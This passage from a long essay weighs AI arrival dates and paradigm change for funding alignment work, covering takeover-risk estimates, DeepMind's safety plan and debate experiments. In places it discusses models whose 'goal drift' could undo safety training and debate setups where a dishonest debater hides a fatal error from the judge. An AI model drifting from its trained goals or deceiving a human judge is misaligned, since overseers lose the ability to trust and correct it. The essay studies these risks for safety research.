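| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. In 2027 they worry most about a small group seizing power, and in 2045 about the greater influence of authoritarian governments. The 2035 figure is 1.29 times the 2027 figure for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. So on Taylor's numbers, work aimed at 2027 has more leverage only if it reduces takeover risk by at least 29% more than the same work would in 2035. On MacAskill's, it must reduce the risk by at least 54% more. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. For someone who considers 2035 twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk about 2.6 times as much on Taylor's numbers, or 3.1 times on MacAskill's.

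Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately meet that threshold, and advises them to concentrate on early arrival. It advises funders to think about dates closer to 2035. If AI comes by 2027, the field will be short of people rather than money, because there is too little time to train newcomers or start large projects. If it comes in 2035, money can achieve more, and funders might even be able to pay for AI systems that do research as well as humans and are still under control. For work that would improve a future without AI takeover, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends still later dates.

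Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in the numbers. They call the note rough and some of the inputs "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The agreement between their two rows is also weaker than it looks, because they have different ideas of what a good future requires and happen to reach the same ranking. Taylor gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will have influence in the 2027 scenario, while MacAskill gives 16%. They consider the method more important than the figures.

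Their advice still helps with hiring, because it sorts people by whether they can start now. An economist who already knows the alignment literature can start now, while a machine-learning graduate who has never worked on safety may not be ready by the end of 2027.

### The argument between Ord and Greenblatt

When Ord published his timeline in March 2026, he added that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results. His examples include founding a research field, foundational research, completing a PhD and making a major career change. These are roughly the ways outsiders enter alignment. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

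Ord thinks that governments and the public do far too little to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that the professionals are betting on it rather than just hedging against it, though he concedes that it is hard to see everything they are working on.

The main reply in the comments came from Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He agrees that forecasts should be broad but believes that most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on early arrival. He gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. He also argues that work on early arrival has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, plans are easier to make when the world has changed less, and the danger is greater, so there is more of it to remove.

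The last reason holds only if extra work can reduce the danger. Oscar Delaney explains in *What timelines to act on* that someone who considers disaster almost certain if AI comes early should prepare for later dates, when there is still a chance of success.

Greenblatt's most interesting claim is about transfer. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and expects less of the reverse. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of its value that early-arrival work keeps if AI comes late, and b the share that late-arrival work keeps if AI comes early. Early-arrival work is then worth v(S) + a × v(L), and late-arrival work v(L) + b × v(S). Early-arrival work is the better choice when

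v(S)/v(L) > (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Without transfer, the threshold is 1. If early-arrival work keeps 80% of its value and late-arrival work keeps 40%, the threshold falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. Even the growth model's 2015 figure of 0.66 would then favour aiming at early arrival. Transfer also limits how far the past-work ratio can fall, because work on early arrival that carries over also counts towards late arrival. If 80% carries over, the ratio cannot drop below 0.8, so the lowest row of the table, which assumes a ratio of one third, is impossible.

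Greenblatt relies on a judgment about how both shares tend to turn out in practice, without measurements. That judgment is reasonable for a test of dangerous behaviour that researchers develop on a 2026 language model, because developers can keep using the test as long as they build similar models. If developers change how they build models, a could be much lower. The value of b depends on the kind of work. Half-finished brain maps would be almost useless in 2029, but a proof about AI debate intended for the 2040s would help in 2029 if it were ready by then. Both shares may be high for this kind of theory, in which case the threshold can again be close to 1.

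Another commenter doubted that preparing for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies also cite early arrival as a reason to push ahead. That is a fair objection to joining a company that trains frontier models, but it hardly applies to working as a theorist or outside evaluator.

In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord has since conceded that early-arrival work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it concerns the period when society is least prepared. He still wants a portfolio in which somebody works on every plausible date. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build something over ten years should take it. One of his examples of worthwhile slow work is developing alternatives to current alignment methods.

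The two men therefore mostly agree on the principle. They disagree about how much of the field should aim at early arrival and how much already does, and neither has figures for the second. Delaney suggests counting how the safety community divides its effort between arrival dates. That count would also supply the past-work ratio that the growth model depends on.

Fear of regret is a poor guide to choosing between early-arrival and late-arrival research. Cotton-Barratt thought in 2015 that fear of looking silly kept people away from early-arrival work, since most of them would spend 20 years preparing for something that did not happen. Ord now sees people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work pointless. Such regret is real, but it does not show that the decision was wrong given what the person knew.

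### From early arrival to machine-learning specialists

The case for aiming research at early arrival, even if entirely correct, does not imply that a funder should hire machine-learning specialists, and none of these models includes that step. Cotton-Barratt writes that early arrival favours "object-level work", which is work on the problem itself rather than on recruiting or strategy. His example is the value-loading problem of how to give an AI system the right values, which philosophers have as much reason to study as engineers do. Delaney's example of work that would be useful on very short timelines is internal policy and governance at AI companies. Aiming at early arrival may even be a reason to do less alignment research. One reader of Ord's essay argued that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment first, so more people should try to delay AI.

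The case for hiring only specialists also assumes that outsiders would contribute much less before an early deadline. The time outsiders need to prepare is only weak evidence for this. Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early arrival are slightly stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That is about the start of 2029 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Ord and 2043 for the expert panel. An outsider who started in March 2026 and needed three years to prepare would be ready in March 2029, shortly after Kokotajlo's date but years before the other two.

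Diminishing returns favour outsiders. Suppose that machine-learning specialists and outsiders work on separate problems that matter equally if AI comes early, and that the specialists' problem will receive four times as much work. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work on the outsiders' problem is worth four times as much. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the specialist is about 1.3 times as likely to be in time (90% against 68%), so the specialist would have to be about three times as productive to be the better hire (4 ÷ 1.3). It is easy to believe that specialists have that large an advantage in finding inputs that make a model misbehave, but an economist is probably more productive than a specialist at designing contracts for AI agents. The factor of four is invented, but some such comparison is needed before concluding that machine-learning specialists should be hired because AI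 may arrive early.

The opposite step is no safer, since a funder who prepares for late arrival could spend the extra years training hundreds of machine-learning students.

These models account for the methods used to build AI through n, the relevance of work done today. Delaney's example of a late arrival that is hard to prepare for is AI built without large language models after a long slump. If methods changed within the next five years, n would also be lower for early arrival, which would weaken the case for aiming at it.

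## What would count as the end of the deep-learning paradigm, and how likely it is

A funder who hires machine-learning specialists is counting on developers to still be training large neural networks when the specialists' results are ready. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is, partly because it's unclear what would count as the end of the paradigm. Several prominent critics of today's methods expect another kind of machine learning to replace them. A complete departure from machine learning looks unlikely over the next ten years, but a much smaller change could make a lot of alignment work useless.

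### Four degrees of change

The smallest change is to train larger networks on more data with more computing power. Developers can also keep the networks and change the training. Today's reasoning models come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Continual learning would let a model keep learning from experience after release.

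A bigger step would be a different learning system, such as model-based reinforcement learning with a world model. The world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, and the system uses those predictions to choose actions. Finally, developers could leave machine learning altogether, for example by building expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, or brain uploads, which are computer copies of particular people's brains.

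| Change | Inside Google DeepMind's "current paradigm"? | Would much current alignment work stop applying? |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | Yes | No |
| New training methods on the same networks | Yes | Usually not, but continual learning might have this effect |
| Different learning systems | Mostly | Depends on the system |
| Methods outside machine learning | No | Yes |

The last column is the one that matters for hiring, because a paradigm change is one that makes much current alignment work inapplicable. An engineer's classification of continual learning doesn't settle whether it is a paradigm change in this sense, because a test before release reveals little about a system that will have learned new things a month later. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), points out that such an AI may fail to understand something when developers test it and then work it out afterwards.

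DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, sets aside "goal drift", in which powerful reasoning while a model is running changes its concepts and, with them, its goals. They thought models were still too poor at learning on the fly for this to be a pressing concern, and advised developers to keep checking. A model capable of such drift might undo the safety that training had put in place. An important part of the plan could therefore fail even if its assumption that the current paradigm continues turns out to be correct.

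Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the word "paradigm", used it differently. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a paradigm is an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model for choosing problems and judging solutions. A shift comes when the community runs into too many problems it can't solve with the old model and adopts another. AI researchers could abandon language models for world models, which would be a revolution in this sense, and most safety tests might still work. Continual learning could undermine many of those tests even if researchers didn't see it as a revolution.

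### The case that today's methods will last

DeepMind's plan assumes that developers will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, which Shah and colleagues call the "current paradigm continuation" assumption. They define this paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently.

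That assumption is broad. In *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the paper, soon after it came out how much would have to change to break the assumption. Albanie answered that developers could abandon the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, without breaking it. Even evolutionary algorithms, which improve a system through random variation and selection, would fit. Brain uploads would not, and neither would systems that acquired their abilities without much learning. Filan noted that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research. DeepMind's broad assumption is easier to accept, but a funder who accepts it still may not know whether a specialist's work on language models will keep its value.

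Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could fail. Progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm could replace the current one.

They argue against the idea of a wall by noting that past progress came from more computation, more data and better algorithms, and that all three can plausibly keep growing at about their recent rates until 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) grew at their peaks. They rely on a study by the research group Epoch AI, which looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and the time that signals need to pass through a network. Epoch concluded that none of these should prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4's. Better algorithms have also halved the computation that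 language models need for a given performance about every eight months.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that more inputs will keep producing more capable AI. Shah and colleagues would be surprised if this relationship stopped holding, but they claim only "reasonable support" for expecting it to continue.

Shah and colleagues argue that the money and expertise companies have already committed to deep learning make a replacement less likely. Data centres designed for today's methods would suit a rival less well, and universities have trained a large workforce in those methods. As long as current methods keep improving, investors have less reason to pay for riskier research that takes longer. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative that comes close to matching current methods. However, they note that a cheaper method becomes more attractive as costs rise, and the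 cost of training the most advanced systems has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

They expect that if AI progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller because AI will barely advance. They think it would be worse if another paradigm replaced deep learning, because AI would keep improving while they reconsidered their plans.

These two outcomes are connected. If progress in deep learning stalled, investors would have more reason to look for alternatives, and a rival would have less catching up to do. A stall could therefore lead to a replacement some years later, and safety researchers who had relaxed in the meantime would be badly prepared for it.

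### What the results of 2026 add

Results from 2026 are, so far, evidence against deep learning hitting a wall. Shah and colleagues had cited the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of learning on the fly. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard surrounding software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

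Such a large rise within six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods had already reached their limit, but it does not show that they are enough for transformative AI. Solving an unfamiliar game is different from remembering months later what was learned from it, or from running a project for years. No set of puzzles can settle whether an AI could pass Byrnes's much harder test, which is to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

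The scores also have mixed implications for how long safety work will stay useful. They support DeepMind's assumption about methods, but if models are now getting good at learning on the fly, they also weaken one of DeepMind's reasons for ignoring goal drift.

### Byrnes's case for a new kind of learning system

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. The whole brain design has to fit into a rather small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for. He concludes that a learning algorithm this powerful must exist and, because theories of the cortex contradict one another, that nobody has found it yet.

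Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. He guesses that one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train it. Once brain-like AI does anything impressive, he expects that zero to 30 person-years of further research would turn it into superintelligence. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the same step.

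One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but replies that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, took a strangely long time to appear.

The cortex is good evidence that a very different and more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that AI needs one. Byrnes's conclusion depends on the claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or software developers add, and he says he won't argue for that claim in this essay. He also estimates that over 95% of people in alignment, safety and AI governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If he is right about both, nearly the whole field is preparing for the wrong system. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a website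 for alignment research, he had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that did not rest on the majority view.

### The replies to Byrnes

Greenblatt, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that a new paradigm may come but expects it to arrive more gradually than the post does. He thinks developers will have a poor version before a good one, may combine it with language models, and will probably first get it to work with enormous computing power. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also doubts that a simple core idea makes for quick development. He writes that the core of modern language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet reaching today's models took many years of research.

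Byrnes thinks that adding imitation to a brain-like system would hinder it. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played decently before a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt replies that this comparison supports his own view, because it implies that language models will do a substantial part of human work before anything replaces them. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's.

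The evidence from Go doesn't settle how fast the change would be. Programs took many years to go from moderate human play to champion level, but one version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best in about 25 hours of training. Greenblatt warns that progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast.

Another commenter argued that because evolution improves brains in small steps that each have to be useful, partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. The best reply came from a reader who pointed out that inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but an engineer who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

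In this exchange, Greenblatt gives some of the few numerical estimates of how AGI will be built. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks it about 65% likely that language models will have essentially scaled up to AGI, or at least to full automation of AI research. He could not imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He gives only about 30% to *superintelligence* coming essentially from scaled-up language models, and about 3% to a small team with little computing power producing it within two weeks. So Greenblatt, a leading critic of Byrnes's scenario, still leaves roughly a third of the probability to other routes to AGI. Some of those routes would involve other neural networks to which much safety work might still apply, so his estimate for a paradigm change that matters for hiring is probably lower.

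### LeCun, new laboratories and a survey

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, in abstract form rather than in every detail, and then chooses the actions with the best predicted results. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company, AMI Labs. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience, through reinforcement learning, instead of from human text.

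Both companies would still be training neural networks. Their systems would fit DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm, and Shah and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example of it. The companies' success would end the dominance of language models without ending deep learning. The effect on alignment would depend on how closely safety work is tied to language. Developers can look for warning signs in the reasoning that a language model writes down, but a system that plans with abstract predictions might not produce any readable reasoning. The new companies also show that some investors will fund alternatives while language models are still improving, which slightly weakens DeepMind's argument about incentives.

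TechSpot reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. This seems to show that most researchers expect current methods to fail to reach AGI. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers, who worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

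However, the question was about scaling up, the smallest of the four changes. Someone who expects reinforcement learning or continual learning to supply what is missing could answer "very unlikely" and still expect deep learning to last for decades. The Decoder lists the shortcomings the panel identified, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no human-like memory for past events. Researchers could try to fix all these with new training methods or different neural networks.

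People who train the largest models can also have been only a small minority of the sample, since Van der Weij notes that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose embodied AI, and if a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 people. All of them answered before any of the results from 2026.

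### How the date and the method are linked

A simple model shows how much a later arrival date raises the chance of a changed method. Suppose that each year brings the same chance h of a paradigm change. The current method then survives for t years with probability

(1 − h)ᵗ

If the deep-learning paradigm had an illustrative 5% chance of ending each year, it would have an 86% chance of lasting 3 years, a 60% chance of lasting 10 years and a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

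Filan suggested estimating the rate from the record so far. If about 12 years have passed without a change, the yearly chance should be somewhere around 1 in 12. He was applying Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. The full rule doesn't settle on a single rate. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, and after n years without a change, it gives the chance of surviving another t years as

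(n + 1)/(n + t + 1)

Deep learning was still a backwater in 2012, as Byrnes observes. Counting from then gives n = 14.

| Assumption | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 in 12 a year | 77% | 42% | 18% |
| Laplace's rule, 14 years without a change | 83% | 60% | 43% |

Laplace's rule gives the highest long-run probability that deep learning lasts, because each further year without a change suggests that the underlying rate is low. But the record is short, and it depends on what counts as a change. Someone who thinks the move to language models made most earlier safety work obsolete would start counting much later and get a higher rate. The true rate may also vary from year to year, and would probably rise if progress stalled or AI systems took over much of AI research.

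If the current method has a 5% chance of being replaced each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting until 2030 (Kokotajlo's median date), a 54% chance of lasting until 2038 (Ord's date) and a 29% chance of lasting until 2050 (the expert panel's date). Someone with short timelines therefore has some reason to expect today's methods to last that long, even without special confidence in deep learning.

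The same calculation can be used to compare the funder's two advisers, who both put the chance of early arrival at 50%. The first assigned the whole 30% chance of a changed method to late arrival, while the second split it equally between early and late. Suppose early means three years from now, late means ten, and the method has a 5% chance of changing each year. The chance of a changed method is then 0.5 × 0.14 = 7% with early arrival and 0.5 × 0.40 = 20% with late arrival. This is about halfway between the two advisers' estimates, so the first was right that the date and the method are linked but overstated the link.

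### A new method that arrives suddenly

This link disappears on Byrnes's view, because he thinks superintelligence cannot arrive until the method changes. The chance of a changed method is then 100%, whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050. In 2025 he guessed that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but stressed that nobody knows. He expects it to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years at most, and possibly within a week.

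Byrnes's view matters even to a funder who isn't convinced by it. Suppose the funder gives it a weight of 20% and otherwise assumes a 5% yearly chance of change. If AI arrives in three years, the chance that its method has changed rises from 14% to 31% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.14). If it arrives in ten years, the chance rises from 40% to 52%. The three-year figure is somewhat too high, because Byrnes doubts that AI will arrive in under five years, so a very early arrival would be evidence against his view.

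A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if language models stall, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm. Another replied that computing power is becoming cheap enough for many more people to try. This second commenter estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. They still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if current progress fizzles out. If language models stall, AGI will probably arrive later, though a new method could still produce it early.

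A sudden change would also leave very little time to hire. If a funder waits until a new method looks promising and Byrnes is right about its speed, a trained outsider who needs three years to contribute will be too late, and even a specialist who needs one year may be. Only people already studying that kind of system could help, which is why Byrnes works on brain-like AI now. Greenblatt expects a slower transition, lasting between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. That would give more warning, but the outsider would still be too late under much of that range.

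## What carries over when the method of building AI changes

Premises 3 and 4 predict what happens to alignment work when developers change how they build AI, and one large change has already happened. From about 2013 to 2019, alignment researchers mostly had in mind agents that learned to play games by reinforcement learning. Then language models overtook those agents. Many detailed findings about the older systems stopped being useful, but several leading alignment researchers moved to language models within a few years, and the field still works on some of the problems they had posed. This history therefore supports the first half of premise 4 for research results, but much less for the researchers themselves. It gives very little support to the second half, which says that other disciplines gain.

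Neuroscience became less relevant to building AI as the method changed. According to Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games borrowed the ideas that the hippocampus rehearses past experience and that some dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. The transformer draws little on neuroscience. A funder who had hired neuroscientists in 2013 in case the method changed would have hired from the wrong discipline, even though the method did change.

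### Five lines of work, before and after

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short video clips of a game-playing agent or a simulated robot. A network called a reward model learned to give each clip a score R that predicted people's choices:

chance of preferring A to B = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

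If one clip of the agent's behaviour scores one point higher than another, a person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The agent then practised whatever earned high scores. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

The formula works equally well if A and B are paragraphs. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of one of these models to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still lists learning from people's preferences as part of modern alignment training. Christiano came to this work from a PhD in learning theory and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021).

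Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, so they tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. Irving has a PhD in computer science and had worked on computational physics and geometry, partly for film studios, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He traces debate to work in complexity theory on how to check a computation too large to repeat, in an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. Researchers now run debates between language models, but with a couple of rounds, not the dozens he had imagined.

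Chris Olah led an effort at OpenAI to work out what small groups of neurons compute in a network that recognises images. *Zoom In* (2020), a paper from that work, describes neurons that detect curves, and a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows. Knowing about curve detectors doesn't help explain a chatbot, but Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and asked the same question about language models, using new mathematics for the parts that image networks lack. By 2025 they could trace how a Claude model chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it.

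In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other computer scientists at Berkeley introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a robot as players in a game with a shared payoff that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the payoff from what the person does, which gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction. The game is very hard to solve when people might want many different things. A Berkeley group managed to solve it in 2025 for an assistant that helps people build in Minecraft, but no leading developer has announced that it trains its main models this way.

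The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employed mathematicians and computer scientists to work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent should reason, for instance about itself or about mathematical statements it has not had time to check. This work did not depend on neural networks, so language models did not make it obsolete. But AI developers did not use it before language models arrived, and they do not appear to use it now. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

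| Work | Main researchers' training | First tested on | Use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | Learning theory, machine learning, physics | Atari games, simulated robots | Standard in training language models |
| Debate | Computer science, learning theory, physics | Images of digits | Active research, in a simplified form |
| Circuit analysis | Machine learning, partly self-taught | Image networks | Rebuilt for language models; old findings little used |
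| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Computer science, robotics | Small simulated worlds | Mostly as an idea |
| Agent foundations | Mathematics, computer science | Ideal agents on paper | Almost none |

Knowledge of one architecture lost the most value, as the curve detectors show. Researchers carried over general experimental skills, such as knowing how to collect reliable comparisons or how to check that a neuron does what it seems to do. The framing of a problem could last even longer, because any very capable AI raises the question of how people can judge an answer they could not have produced. Fields outside machine learning also contributed most to framings, since debate came from complexity theory and the Berkeley game from game theory. But work that does not depend on the method can still go unused, as agent foundations shows.

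### What became of the plan for social scientists

In 2019, OpenAI called for social scientists to help study a kind of AI that did not exist yet. Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who wrote the call, wanted to know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They suspected that debate would correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. Since no AI could debate, they planned to have two people, one honest and one lying, argue before a human judge. The experiment therefore needed no machine learning.

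In Irving and Askell's prototype, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters could claim anything, but each could reveal a single pixel, the only move that could not be a lie. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. Irving and Askell distrusted this result because a judge could expose the liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to lie that fast, but an AI might not. In another trial, experts debated theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so in the next version the judge could ask questions. Because of problems like these, Irving and Askell wanted colleagues who design experiments on people professionally.

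Beth Barnes, a former research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist (Filan, 2021), ran larger experiments at OpenAI. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work as following from the 2019 call. The four main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang, who had trained as a cognitive psychologist. Ouyang later became first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions.

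In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a flaw that the theory had missed. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the faulty step, so the judge has little reason to believe them. The original theory had assumed that the debaters could answer every question that came up. According to Irving, the human debaters discovered by playing that they could win by steering towards questions nobody could answer.

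This is the clearest case of work that survived the change, because the flaw is the same whether the debaters are people, language models or something else. The flaw is also still unsolved. Irving said in early 2026 that a 2025 paper that tried to address it contained a mistake, and that a revision was coming. He probably meant the paper on prover-estimator debate, in which case its guarantee is provisional until the revision appears. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, so ten arguments that share one hidden mistake can look like ten independent reasons.

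The hiring plan mostly stalled, and the field made little use of the head start of about three years that human stand-ins had given it. Irving says that almost nothing happened for years after Barnes's work, that he failed to get it started at DeepMind, and that he regrets the lost time. As late as autumn 2023, researchers at Anthropic were testing whether Claude 2-level models were good enough for debate research, according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*.

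Experiments with people remained useful after language models arrived. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judge had not read. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer, although the difference was barely statistically significant. Irving mentions a similar experiment with language models, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which the system checked that quotations from the story were genuine. Honest debaters kept winning even without the check, although a skilled liar should then have done just as well. The models may have been bad at lying, or disposed to tell the truth. A competitive student debater may be a better substitute than the language models of 2024 for predicting what a much stronger AI could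 do to a judge.

Irving is making much the same case again in a paper with Voudouris and colleagues. They argue that every stage of alignment training depends on human judgements that researchers have hardly examined, and they list five weak points, including conflicting values and the difficulty of checking work that needs expertise. UK AISI wants cognitive scientists to design procedures that get better judgements out of people, for example by combining several people's views or using AI models to help them think. The question from 2019 is still open, though partly because so few people have tried to answer it.

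### Christiano's case for starting with known methods

Christiano gave the classic defence of working on known methods in November 2016. He used "prosaic" AGI to mean AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put its chance at more than 10% and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

His main reason was that researchers could start immediately. Nobody had an alignment method that would work for even one plausible design, so not knowing the details of the eventual system was hardly their main obstacle. He also argued that knowing the design in advance would help only so much, even if work on each possible design were useless for all the others. Researchers who bet on the most likely design would be right with some probability p, so knowing the design could speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p. If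 deep learning has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, the factor is at most 1.7, which is a weak reason to wait.

He also expected much to carry over if he was wrong, because any new kind of AI would probably reuse many of the same techniques and raise some of the same difficulties. He thought that even someone certain that another conceptual change was coming would do well to work with a concrete, existing system.

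Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If this problem has no solution, people need to know early, because the only protection left would be an agreement not to build such systems.

The change to language models partly supports his view. He expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, but language models got most of their abilities by imitating text. His method of learning from preferences carried over despite that mistake. However, both kinds of system are neural networks that learn from a score, and methods might carry over less well after a larger change.

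A funder can accept the argument and still hire people who aren't machine-learning specialists. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about a fund for alignment research, Christiano expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine-learning research or to people with unusual backgrounds. His bound also favours whichever design is most likely, whether or not that is deep learning, and Steven Byrnes thinks it is something else.

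### What brain-like AI would need from neuroscience

Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that the source code of a brain-like AI will have a slot where its programmers can put any reward function they want. If they put the wrong code there, the AI will not care whether people live or die, and nobody knows what the right code would be. He thinks that even human kindness ultimately comes from the brain's innate rewards, because learning alone does not produce motives. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever.

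Copying a list of human drives into the slot would not be enough. People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of a respected colleague, even though a fixed circuit cannot contain the concept of a respected colleague. According to Asterisk, Byrnes explains this by proposing that the brain contains many learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict, from what the person is thinking, what some innate circuit is about to do, such as produce laughter or goosebumps. These predictions connect abstract thoughts to primitive rewards.

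Songbirds offer some support. A young bird remembers an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the reward depends on both what the bird has learned and the situation. Designers of brain-like AI will need a similar link between learned concepts and fixed rewards, and neuroscientists are most likely to find out how it works.

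Byrnes does not think today's alignment methods can do this job. In his view, language models mostly follow instructions sensibly because they imitate people, and a brain-like AI would not learn that way. He also doubts that interpretability, which includes circuit analysis, would be enough. Researchers would face millions of learned concepts that keep changing while the system runs, and a company that stopped to inspect them might lose to one that did not.

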